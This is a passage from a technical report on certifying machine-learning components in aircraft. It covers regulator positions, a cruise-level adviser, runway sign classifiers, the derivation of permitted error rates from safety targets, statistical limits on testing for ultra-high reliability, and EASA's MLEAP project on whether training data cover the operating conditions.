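| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output calculation is | Tests support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs are off by more than 500 ft |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes slightly | An extra 100 kg lowers the recommendation by 20 ft |
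| Data completeness | Whether the modelling data cover all valid input values | The data stop at 75 tonnes, so the heaviest aircraft are missing |

The FAA expects each applicant to turn these characteristics into requirements for its own system and to show that the deployed system meets them. The characteristics describe the finished model, whereas many of EASA's objectives describe how developers should work. The FAA prefers to focus on the finished model, so it is uneasy about the draft joint standard, which it thinks concentrates too much on process. It has attached no numbers to the characteristics, which is sensible because an error of 200 feet matters more in a landing aid than in a cruise adviser.

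The FAA counts behaviour as unintended only when the input lies outside the operational design domain. Cofer also counts bad answers inside the domain, at points between the training examples. Suppose the made-up network works well except in one case in 10,000, where it is off by 10,000 feet. That fault adds one foot to the average error. An applicant would have to look for the worst error as well as the average to find it.

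Aircraft cruise at set levels, often 2,000 feet apart for traffic going the same way, so a small change in the inputs must sometimes move a useful recommendation from one level to the next. A simple limit on sensitivity, meaning how fast the output may change as the inputs change, would rule out these jumps.

### Recommended Cruise Level

An airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel, so its most economical altitude generally rises. Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests a suitable altitude to the pilot. A conventional algorithm can calculate this but needs a lot of computing, so Collins replaced it with a compact neural network. Cofer classes such functions among those where machine learning is unnecessary and only saves memory or computing time.

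Collins chose such a modest function on purpose. Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, said at a panel the goal was "to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The function only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them, so it was placed at level D. Collins and the FAA could then work out what evidence a network needs without exposing flights to much risk.

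Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, describe what happened next. Collins sent the FAA a white paper on three matters:

- the design of the network, its intended use and its operational design domain;
- the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and the training procedure with its tools and settings;
- test results showing that the trained model met its requirements.

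This goes beyond the black-box testing that level D usually involves. Cofer had suggested in 2023 that a network at this level might also need a stated operational design domain, its training and verification data, and a description of its basic architecture. The white paper covered similar material.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in approved issue paper SP06883WI-Q. The paper establishes how the new kinds of evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules for this network. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment. Being a small part of a larger piece of software did not reduce the requirements the network had to meet.

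An approved issue paper is an agreement about how to show compliance, so the case establishes only that the FAA accepted a method for one small network. Collins would still need the FAA's authorisation for a product containing the network, and a separate approval to install that product on an aircraft. Ford said that Collins had worked with the FAA for over a year and "proved it could be done", and Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise conclude that existing processes can certify new machine learning algorithms. But neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues name an authorised product or an aircraft that carries one, and no such equipment appears to have entered service by December 2026.

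It is also hard for anyone else to reuse, because neither account gives the size of the network, its error or the number of test cases. Another company can learn which topics to cover but not how much evidence was enough. The FAA's planned position papers were supposed to provide that kind of detail.

### A sign reader at level D

The academic case is better documented, partly because no commercial product depends on it. The first section described Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel's theoretical argument that a network could meet every level D objective. Their paper *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* applies it to a hypothetical Runway Sign Classifier. A forward-facing camera films the airport as the aircraft taxis. A neural network finds each sign in the image, draws a box around it and classifies it as mandatory (red) or informative (yellow). Ordinary text-recognition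 software then reads the sign.

The researchers imagined three versions of the sign reader, all using the same network. The first reads signs aloud to the pilot, and they put it at level D because the pilot can still see the sign and controls the aircraft. The second warns the crew about a sign such as "do not enter" and brakes if nobody reacts, and they put it at level C. The third steers a pilotless aircraft and would need level B or A. They did no formal safety assessment, so these levels are reasoned assumptions.

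The level D version had to recognise signs less than 75 metres away, in normal light and clear visibility, with a precision of at least 95 percent. The researchers chose these numbers arbitrarily. They used a flight simulator to produce about 1,000 labelled images of four American airports and kept 500, using 55 percent for training, 15 percent for tuning and 30 percent for testing. They also labelled about 50 real frames from cockpit videos on YouTube. Average precision exceeded 99 percent on the simulated and real test images combined.

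That figure is weaker than it looks. "Precision" here means the share of actual signs that the network found and classified correctly, which most engineers call recall, so a false alarm beside a real sign would not lower it. (The researchers separately tested that the network ignored other objects with text on them.) The test images also influenced the training. The network at first did worse on them than on the tuning images, so the researchers studied the failures, corrected labels, added training images and tried again until it passed. This process is harmless for fixing ordinary software bugs, but each round fits a trained network a little more closely to the test images, so the final score may overstate how well it would do on new ones.

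The 50 real images are too few to show that the network met the requirement, which allowed an error rate of 5 percent. Even if the network had read all 50 correctly, the result would show only that its error rate was below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The researchers say that they wanted to demonstrate the method and that labelling a full set of real images would be expensive. They also used the real images for further training after testing, and they give no separate score for them.

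The study is stronger on DO-178C itself. The researchers considered eleven of the standard's development and verification objectives at level D relevant. They treated the training images as part of the software's requirements and had colleagues review them for accuracy and consistency. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, so a reviewer could see that every requirement had a test. They left out three objectives, on software architecture, loading the program and compatibility with the aircraft's computer, because a network raises no special difficulty there. They concluded that a developer can meet all eleven.

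This seems right, and it also shows how little level D requires. Colleagues can review 275 training images one by one, but a product might need a million. The eleven objectives also don't specify how many real images are enough. A developer could meet them all with the evidence in this study, which would not persuade a careful engineer that the network reads real signs 95 percent of the time. The FAA seems to share this concern. It states on its page *Technical Discipline* that assuring the safety of machine learning "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

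### Two networks at level C

At level C, the objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage apply, and a network cannot meet them in the ordinary way. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications*, proposed compensating through the system's architecture. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *Runway Sign Classifier*, built such a system. Two different networks process the same camera image, and a conventional safety monitor compares their outputs and marks the result as invalid if they disagree. Aviation has long used dissimilar channels in this way, and the researchers argue that with this design each network needs only level D while the whole system counts as level C.

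The researchers worked hard to make the two networks different. The original uses a fast detector with 19 layers in its main part, built in MATLAB. The new network uses a slower two-stage detector with 50 layers, written in Python. A different person developed it, using images from a different flight simulator. The requirements also call for different hardware, though the researchers did not install the networks on aircraft computers in this study.

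The new network scored 100 percent average precision on its own test images. To compare the two networks, the monitor checks that both report the same class of sign, then divides the area where their boxes overlap by the total area the boxes cover. The result ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. The average score was 0.66, and the researchers set the minimum at 0.32 so that the system would be available more than 95 percent of the time.

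They thus chose the limit to keep the system running, and it is loose enough that two boxes of equal size still pass when one is shifted sideways from the other by half its width. More importantly, the safety argument depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, and the study gives no figure for this. If each network were wrong once in 100 images, and the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong once in 10,000. But if one image in 200 is so badly lit that any network misreads it, both will be wrong at least once in 200, however different their code is. Since there are only two classes, two networks that both misclassify a sign must give the same wrong answer, and the monitor would let it through.

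The monitor protects against false information far better than against missed signs, which may be the greater danger for a system meant to stop an aircraft from entering a runway. If only one network detects a "do not enter" sign, the monitor blocks the output and the automatic brake doesn't get the information it needs, though the invalid flag can still alert the crew. If both networks miss the sign, there is no flag and no automatic braking.

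The researchers examined 23 objectives that level C adds. They met 14 directly and covered four, on testing the executable code, by testing the model. A network cannot meet the remaining five, which include tracing it to its requirements and covering its structure with tests, so the researchers justified these through the architecture. That justification depends on the two channels being independent, which the study supports with differences in design, not with a measured rate of shared errors. The paper's subtitle goes a little far in calling the system "certifiable", but the system is a reasonable proposal that a developer could take to an authority.

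The study also contributed a tool that links each image to written data requirements, such as fog, dusk or a particular airport, and counts the images for each. One table lists 228 images in fair weather and 48 in snow. These counts are useful, but they don't show what the data requirements leave out. The published data requirements specify signs at distances of 10 to 16 metres, while the system requirement, carried over unchanged from the level D study, covers anything under 75 metres. A chart of images per data requirement would therefore look complete without giving any information about signs 50 metres away.

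### When the right answer is known

The FAA distinguishes in its roadmap between networks that replace an equation too slow to solve in flight and networks that recognise things in images. The cruise adviser is the first kind and the sign reader is the second, and this difference matters more than their shared level D.

The old algorithm can supply the correct answer for every input to the cruise adviser. Suppose the function has five inputs and an engineer tries 20 values of each, for 3.2 million combinations. If the algorithm takes a second for each, 40 processors can produce all the answers in about a day, and the engineer can compare every one with the network's output. Gaps remain between the tested values, but a finer grid or a mathematical proof can narrow them. Cofer thinks developers may be able to show that networks this simple have no unintended functions, and would consider such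 networks even at level A.

The comparison shows that the network copies the algorithm, including any mistakes in it, but not that the recommended altitude is the best one when the wind forecast is wrong. The conventional software has the same limitation, and authorities already know how to assess that software, so the only new question is how closely the network follows the original.

The sign reader has no original to follow. Its small input image consists of 49,152 numbers, and no algorithm can determine which combinations of them show a runway sign. A person has to label each real image, or a simulator has to generate labelled images using built-in assumptions about what airports look like. There are also too many possible images to cover with a grid. Approval of the cruise adviser's method therefore gives little support to a camera system at the same criticality level, although it shows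 that the FAA will discuss training data and operational design domains as evidence. The next section takes up the statistical question of whether years of trouble-free service at low criticality could support more ambitious approvals.

### How much rests on the pilot

Both cases reached level D on the argument that a pilot can keep the system's errors from causing harm. With the cruise adviser, this requires little of the pilot. A recommendation 2,000 feet too low only wastes some fuel, so it hardly matters whether the pilot notices. A wildly wrong one, such as 10,000 feet in the middle of an ocean crossing, is easy to spot. In controlled airspace, the crew also needs clearance from air traffic control before changing level. The dangerous errors would be plausible ones, above all a recommendation slightly higher than the aircraft can safely fly at its current weight. A developer can remove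 most of that risk with a conventional check against the aircraft's known limits.

The sign reader requires more of the pilot, who has to look at the sign and notice when the voice has read it wrongly. The researchers restricted the system to clear visibility, when the pilot can do this. But the system would be more useful at night or in fog, when the sign is hard to see, and any developer would be tempted to extend it to those conditions. The argument for level D would then be weaker, because the pilot would be less able to catch a misreading.

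Pilots may also stop checking, because people tend to rely too much on automation that is usually right. This problem gets worse as the network gets more accurate. If an aircraft passes 20 signs on each taxi and the network misreads one in 100, the pilot hears a mistake about every five taxis and has reason to stay alert. If the network misreads only one in 10,000, the pilot hears a mistake about every 500 taxis and may have stopped checking by then.

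Neither the sign studies nor the published accounts of the cruise adviser report any test of whether pilots catch wrong advice. The FAA treats such matters as human factors, where it has rules and long experience, unless AI brings risks that other automation does not. This position is reasonable for a cruise adviser, which a pilot cannot tell apart from conventional software. It is less clearly reasonable for a camera system, because a network may fail on a sign that looks ordinary to a human, giving the pilot no hint of when to be suspicious. In comments published by the FAA (2025), an advisory subcommittee accepted that AI is a tool but asked the agency to examine how it differs from traditional automation, and recommended designing it around supporting human pilots.

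The evidence would not be hard to collect. A developer could put crews in a simulator, insert wrong readings at a realistic rate and count how many they catch, including late in a long duty day. The FAA insists that designers remain responsible for what a learned component does, so a designer who relies on pilots to catch errors ought to show that pilots catch them.

This safeguard largely disappears in the braking version of the sign reader. The system brakes after the crew has failed to react to a warning, which is when the pilot is least likely to be checking. The pilot can override a needless stop, but nobody is left to notice a sign that both the system and the pilot have missed.

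## An emergency braking system: from a safety target to a permitted error rate

The designers of the sign readers in the previous section chose their performance figures, such as 95 percent precision, more or less freely. An authority would want such figures to follow from the safety assessment. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives them this way for an aircraft emergency braking system that detects "no entry" signs during taxiing. Pai took the system from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues and made some changes to its design and safety assessment.

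The system can warn the crew or apply the brakes, but Pai's derivation covers only the warning. The pilot is still expected to see the sign and slow down, and the system helps if the pilot is distracted. A missing or mistaken warning therefore counts as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A system that brakes by itself might face a stricter limit. Pai's method would still apply, but with different numbers.

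### Treating wrong answers as random failures

Pai puts the learned component into the fault tree (a diagram of how failures combine to cause a failure condition) and gives it a failure probability, which engineers normally do only for hardware.

This needs some justification, because a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image. The randomness comes from the images, since each possible image appears with some frequency in service. Pai defines the network's failure probability as the combined frequency of the images it gets wrong. This probability depends on the airports as well as the network, and drift can change it.

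Pai then considers only whether the network detects the sign in each image. A *hit* means the network finds the sign and labels it correctly, and anything else is a *miss*. Conventional software looks at twelve results in a row and confirms the sign if enough are hits, in any order.

The figure of twelve images depends partly on stopping distance. At the top taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking. The network has to detect signs from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, enough for twelve images at roughly ten per second.

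Pai also assumes that the camera works and is calibrated, that images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that the processing before the network adds nothing misleading. Finally, Pai assumes that nothing else in view looks like a "no entry" sign. This last assumption is optimistic for a busy airport, and it helps Pai set false alerts aside.

### From the target to a limit per image

The fault tree allows the system to miss signs with a probability of 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft encounters two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure, which in effect sets a limit of 2×10⁻⁴ per sign, or one missed sign in 5,000.

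Suppose that the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the other images. Pai's rule confirms a sign after at least six hits out of twelve, so the system misses the sign when the network misses seven or more images:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵐ, summed over m = 7 to 12

Here C(12, m) is the number of ways to choose m images out of twelve. The result equals 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. The formula then gives one missed sign in about 20,000, so the system could apparently use a network that fails on one image in ten.

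The network may miss about 18 percent of images if the counting rule requires five hits, but only about 9 percent if it requires seven.

Pai also calculates how many images the test set needs. The measured miss rate should be within 0.012 of the true rate, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. This margin is half the gap between 0.124 and 0.1. A standard generalisation bound then gives a minimum of ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 independent images.

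Pai leaves false alerts to future work and concedes that the requirements are too optimistic without them. The same method can set a limit on false alerts. In an invented example, a ten-minute taxi contains about 500 separate stretches of twelve images, and the system is allowed one false alert in 5,000 taxis. Each stretch can then have a false-alert probability of at most 4×10⁻⁷. Under the six-hit rule, and again assuming independent images, the network can report a nonexistent sign in at most about 3 percent of images. This limit is much stricter than the 12 percent allowed for misses because each taxi has hundreds of chances for a false alert and only about two for a missed sign. Relaxing the rule to five hits would reduce misses but make false alerts more likely.

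### Twelve looks at the same sign

The weak point is the assumption that the images are independent. Twelve frames taken within about a second show the same sign in the same light through the same lens. If glare hides the sign in one frame, it probably hides it in the next. In the extreme case, the network gets all twelve right or all twelve wrong. A miss rate of 10 percent per image then means that the network misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

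Pai accepts that the frames are not independent but argues that the requirements are still valid, because the formula is used only to set them, not to verify that a product meets them. On this view, random errors are the worst tolerable case. The argument fails for the limit per image, because clustered errors are worse than random ones and a network can meet the limit while the system misses far too many signs. But Pai also requires the whole component to miss fewer than 2×10⁻⁴ of the signs, which is a sound requirement and the one that matters for safety. Pai adds that developers must verify the requirements on realistic, dependent images.

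Two networks with the same average accuracy can give systems with very different error rates. Suppose each network misses 5 percent of images. The first misses images at random, so by the formula above the system would miss about one sign in two million. The second misses every image of the 5 percent of signs that stand against a low sun, and no others, so the system would miss one sign in 20. A developer can identify the second network by reporting results for each sign and each lighting condition, provided that someone recorded the lighting.

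Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model such clustering using the probability x that a test fails and the probability that the test after a failure also fails. When the second probability is 1, every result repeats the one before. The chance of n successes in a row is then 1 − x for any n, so a thousand successes are no better evidence than one.

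### How many encounters are enough

The natural unit for testing is therefore a whole encounter, such as one approach to one sign, rather than a single frame. If encounters are independent and the system fails in each with probability p, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the 95 percent upper limit on p after n encounters without a failure. A system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, as the tables in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) show.

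Suppose a hypothetical emergency braking system may fail to brake for an obstacle at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and obstacles appear 10⁻³ times per hour. The permitted probability of missing an obstacle is then 10⁻⁵ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻², and about 300 encounters without a failure are enough to support it. The table repeats the calculation for stricter targets.

| Target per hour (invented) | Permitted misses per encounter | Encounters needed without a failure | Flight hours needed without a failure |
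|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 300 | 300,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 3 billion |

The last two columns describe the same evidence, because an aircraft in ordinary service meets one obstacle every 1,000 hours. Testers can save time only by staging encounters, which have to resemble real ones in their mix of weather, lighting and obstacles. The encounters also have to be independent, so 300 approaches to one obstacle on a sunny afternoon would not qualify. If the system fails once, the number of encounters needed for the first target rises from 300 to about 475.

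Showing that a system meets Pai's target of 2×10⁻⁴ per sign would take 15,000 approaches without a miss. Testing on images instead would take 26,393 of them, and they would also have to be independent. If each approach supplies only one independent image, collecting them would take 26,393 approaches, so testing whole approaches takes less work. It also requires no assumption about how the frames are related.

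### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic case against testing for such targets. They considered a system that is allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

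They also examined two ways around this. One is to find and fix bugs and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the fitted trend implied that 23 bugs had to be removed before the failure rate was low enough, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The other is to run three separately written versions and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version independently fails once in a million executions, two fail together in only about three of every 10¹² executions. But the versions may share errors, as the paired sign readers may. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. At stricter levels, testers may not notice such a problem. If shared errors occur once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal none, even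 though the system may fail a thousand times more often than the independence calculation suggests.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, they estimate that testing would take 1.3 years. For emergency braking, the exception helps only with misses. Obstacles are rare, but the camera runs all the time and can cause a false alarm in any second.

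Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with evidence. An assessor who starts with no opinion and sees a system run for t hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the assessor would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours without failure. They did not think the target itself was unreasonable. At 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

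### Prior evidence and worst-case beliefs

Assessors start with some knowledge of how the developers worked and how similar products have performed, but Littlewood and Strigini found that this helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it before those projects, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next one fails is still one in twelve.

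Bayesian methods have another difficulty. They normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, and few engineers can justify so much detail. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. In the version used by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the assessor might say only "I am 90 percent confident that the system meets its engineering goal", where the goal is well below the required limit. Many sets of detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method calculates the result for the most pessimistic of them. If tests reveal no failures, the pessimist puts 90 percent of the belief on a system exactly at the goal and 10 percent on one just over the limit. With prior confidence θ, goal g and limit b, the confidence after n successes is at least

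θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In the invented braking example, the limit b is 0.01 and we can set the goal g at 0.001. An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident that the system meets the goal needs 83 encounters to become 95 percent confident that it meets the limit, compared with about 300 in the classical test. An assessor who starts at 50 percent needs 326. The comparison is loose because Bayesian confidence is the probability that the system meets the limit, while classical confidence describes how hard the test is to pass. For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour and a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, the assessor who starts at 90 percent still needs about 830 million hours. Prior evidence can make a test a few times shorter, which helps when the test is almost feasible but does little for the strictest targets.

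The 90 percent prior confidence also needs evidence to support it. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, the record of similar systems, and the verification of simple safety subsystems. They point out that engineers cannot prove a learned component's design correct, so much of the prior confidence may have to come from the conventional parts around it.

Under this approach, a failure during testing can be hard to make up for with later successes. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a component that can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. If the assessor's prior belief concerns only the total error rate, it leaves open the possibility that a good system never misses. A single miss then counts as overwhelming evidence of a bad system, and no number of further successes restores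 95 percent confidence. If the assessor can also justify a tiny minimum rate for each kind of error, confidence can recover, but this may take a thousand times more successes than an analysis that doesn't distinguish between the errors would require. A log that records failures without their type can therefore make a system look much better than it is.

Salako and Muhammad also tested what happens when the assessor doubts that results are independent. As successes accumulate, the assessor's confidence first rises and then falls, eventually to zero, because a very long run of successes starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions, in which a bad system would also succeed.

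### Simulation, and asking less of each part

Computers can now run far more tests than in 1993. If a simulated encounter takes one second, 100 processors can finish three million in about eight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, welcomed this but noted that the doubt shifts to whether the test equipment and the program that judges each answer are correct. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simulator leaves out a kind of glare that blinds the network, more runs cannot reduce that doubt. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

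*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a statistical method with a similar limitation. The method applies random disturbances to known inputs, fits a bell curve to the network's scores and estimates the failure probability from the tail of the curve. The result describes how often small disturbances cause the network to fail, but not how often an aircraft meets a scene that the network gets wrong.

A more promising approach is to design the aircraft so that no single part needs such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini mention that British nuclear guidelines did not allow claims of a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed a lower probability had to have separate protection. In the braking example with a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, suppose a second safeguard catches all but one in 1,000 of the obstacles the network misses. The network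 may then miss one obstacle in 1,000 instead of one in a million, and 3,000 encounters are enough to support that rate. The safeguard could be a run-time monitor, a simpler function that checks the network while it runs.

Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too, because the safeguard may fail in the same conditions as the network. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood build on an approach by Littlewood and Rushby that avoids measuring this dependence. It pairs a complex channel that has a low measured failure rate with a channel simple enough that it may contain no faults. A channel without faults cannot fail along with the other. If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and there is one chance in 1,000 that the simple one has any fault, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most about one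 in a million. This is probably the best answer to the objection, but it requires a simple channel that can do the job. A laser rangefinder may be enough to stop an aircraft short of a truck, but it cannot read a "no entry" sign.

Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions whether the software has to be so reliable. In Ladkin and Littlewood's summary, safeguards outside the software stop some failures from becoming accidents, and engineers correct faults once they appear in service, so the expected number of accidents has an upper bound. The point about correcting faults is weaker for a neural network because retraining has side effects.

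### Service hours from another role

Could years of trouble-free service in a low-criticality role support a more critical use? Suppose the cruise-altitude adviser from the previous section flies for ten million hours without a failure. The formula gives an upper limit of 3×10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which looks low enough for a much more critical function.

Ladkin and Littlewood explain why such a calculation is usually invalid. It holds only if every failure was detected, and a pilot has little reason to report a recommendation that was 2,000 feet too low. Future inputs must also follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. The service record looks perfect because the combination never occurred, but the software will fail in a new installation where it occasionally does. An adviser moved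 to a new aircraft type, or connected directly to the autopilot, would likewise receive inputs that its record does not cover.

Strictly applied, this condition would make almost all service experience worthless. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, try to count part of it, using conservative Bayesian inference. In their example, an unchanged self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 80 percent confident that the failure rate meets a strict goal in each season, and 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. Given those beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Adding more winter scenarios helps less and less, because the assessor's doubt about the comparison limits what they can show about summer.

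That exchange rate applies to a move to easier conditions. More ambitious approvals usually involve worse weather or less help from the pilot, so the assessor has no grounds for saying that the new role is no worse. Service at level D can still reveal faults, help to describe the operating conditions and give some confidence in the developer, but its hours are weak evidence of the failure rate in a more critical role. Even for a move to a similar role, the developer would have to know which inputs the network received and which answers were wrong, so recording has to start with the first flights.

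## The MLEAP project: showing that the data cover the operating conditions

The failure rates in the previous section hold only if the test encounters resemble those the aircraft will meet. EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to research how a developer could show this. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 on a budget that EASA puts at €1,457,400. Each of the three organisations in the consortium studied one question. LNE, the French national metrology and testing laboratory, studied whether data are complete and representative. Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus, studied generalisation. Numalis, a small software company that analyses neural networks mathematically, studied robustness and stability. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the consortium's views and does not bind EASA.

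### Three applications and their data

The consortium worked on three aviation applications, and slides from the closing event give the results (EASA, 2024). A speech recogniser for air traffic control had to get no more than 10 percent of words wrong. Airbus's version, built from recordings made at a few French airports, did very well on those recordings but badly on public ones from other airports. An image detector had to find dents and lightning strikes in photographs of aircraft with 95 percent accuracy, but it reached 62 percent for dents and 41 percent for lightning strikes. For ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, 45 small networks had to reproduce large tables of precomputed advice exactly, and they came close.

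A shortage of data probably explains the inspection result. One version of the data set had 5,225 photographs of dents but only 37 of lightning strikes, three of which were in the test set. Even if the detector had got all three right, its error rate on lightning strikes could still have been as high as 63 percent, by the 95 percent formula in the previous section.

The work on generalisation and robustness had mixed results. Some generalisation bounds were tight enough to be useful for small networks trained on plenty of data, but they were inconclusive for deep networks, the kind that handle images and speech. Numalis tried to prove that a network trained to recognise craters in space images would give the same answer if every pixel changed slightly. The better of two techniques proved this for 1,212 of 1,312 images when each pixel could change by one brightness level, but for only 157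 when each could change by two. The slides don't establish whether the network is that fragile or the proof technique is too weak.

### Complete or representative

A data set is *complete* if it sufficiently covers the whole operational design domain, and *representative* if its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in real inputs. EASA's executive summary of the project, *MLEAP*, explains that these goals conflict because developers have to add extra examples of rare cases before a network can learn them.

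Suppose one landing in 1,000 takes place in heavy snow. A representative set of 10,000 images would then include about ten with snow, too few to learn from or to test on. Adding 1,000 more snow images makes the set more complete, but snow now makes up 9 percent of it and would count about 90 times too heavily in an overall error rate. A developer can correct for this by measuring the error in snow separately and giving it a weight of one in 1,000. To do so, the developer must know how often landings take place in heavy snow, and the consortium found reliable information on such frequencies one of the hardest things to obtain.

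### What the data methods could measure

LNE found more than 80 methods in the literature and selected about 20 to test, first on toy data and then, if they seemed promising, on the aviation data. These are the main ones.

| Method | What it looks for | Tried on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | Gaps in a plot that squeezes all features into two | ACAS Xu tables, inspection photographs | Showed gaps in data thought to be complete |
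| Uncovered patterns | Combinations of features with too few samples | Mostly toy data | Worked with few features and few values |
| Entropy | Variety within images and classes | Inspection photographs | A coarse first check |
| Sample similarity | How closely two data sets match | A few spoken commands | Erratic and far too slow |
| Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool | Wrong labels, outliers, near-duplicates | Handwritten digits, inspection photographs | Useful for cleaning data |
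| Neuron coverage | How a network's neurons respond to the data | Inspection photographs | Suggested that artificial images taught the network nothing |
| Feature-space measures | Balance between classes as the network represents them | Handwritten digits, inspection photographs | Worked on digits, mostly failed on photographs |
| Risk-based review | Groups that experts expect to be missing | Several kinds of data | Easy to apply, but only as good as the experts |

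LNE tested principal component analysis on the ACAS Xu tables, which were supposed to be complete. In theory, a complete data set fills the plot evenly, but this plot had clear gaps. The gaps probably appeared because each feature takes only a few values (the drone's own speed has 12), so the points fall on separate lines, rather than because data were missing. LNE called the result inconclusive. An engineer with an unfamiliar data set would find it even harder to tell such gaps from missing data.

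The search for uncovered patterns comes closest to what EASA's objectives require. It starts from broad groups such as "snow", works down to narrower ones such as "snow, at dusk, on a short runway", and reports the broadest groups that have fewer samples than a chosen minimum. LNE confirmed that it works on a list of 891 *Titanic* passengers, using three features. But the number of groups grows quickly as features are added. Eight features with ten values each give 11⁸ groups, or about 214 million, because each feature can also be left open. LNE had expected the method to be slow, and perhaps unworkable, on large data sets.

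The similarity method failed on speech. It turns each recording into a list of numbers and measures how well two data sets match. When LNE compared three recordings with exact copies of themselves, the first version gave scores of 85, 88 and 66 percent instead of 100. Other versions were steadier, but one comparison between two sets of three recordings took ten minutes on a laptop, and Airbus's speech data run to about 150 hours.

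Cleanlab flagged 284 blurry images and 143 near-duplicates among 3,659 training photographs of dents, but it examines only the images in the dataset and cannot identify which ones are missing. The number of images is also a poor guide to coverage. For one class of dent, Numalis could remove three quarters of the training images before accuracy began to fall. Most of those images may have been near repeats, or the test images may have been too similar to the remaining training images to show what was lost.

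The consortium concluded that data quality management is at "a low degree of maturity". None of the methods it tested measures completeness or representativeness directly, and experts need to assess each combination of task and data separately. EASA had wanted concrete means of compliance, but for data the project provided tools that can find particular defects, without a criterion for deciding when the data are sufficient.

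### One hundred million cells

EASA suggests a more direct approach in its guidance, which is to divide each parameter's range into intervals and count the data in each cell, or combination of intervals. For a runway detector, the parameters might be distance, height, sideways offset, visibility, the sun's elevation, the sun's direction, runway width and the wear of the markings. Ten intervals for each of these eight parameters give 100 million (10⁸) cells.

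Some cells are redundant or cannot occur. If four of the ten intervals for the sun's elevation lie below the horizon, the sun's direction does not matter in those four, and the 100 combinations of elevation and direction shrink to 64. An aircraft on approach follows a slope, so perhaps 20 of the 100 combinations of distance and height are realistic. That leaves 10⁸ × 0.64 × 0.2, or 12.8 million cells. One approach passes through roughly ten of them, because the weather, the sun and the runway hardly change on the way down. Collecting one image for every cell would therefore take about 1.3 million approaches.

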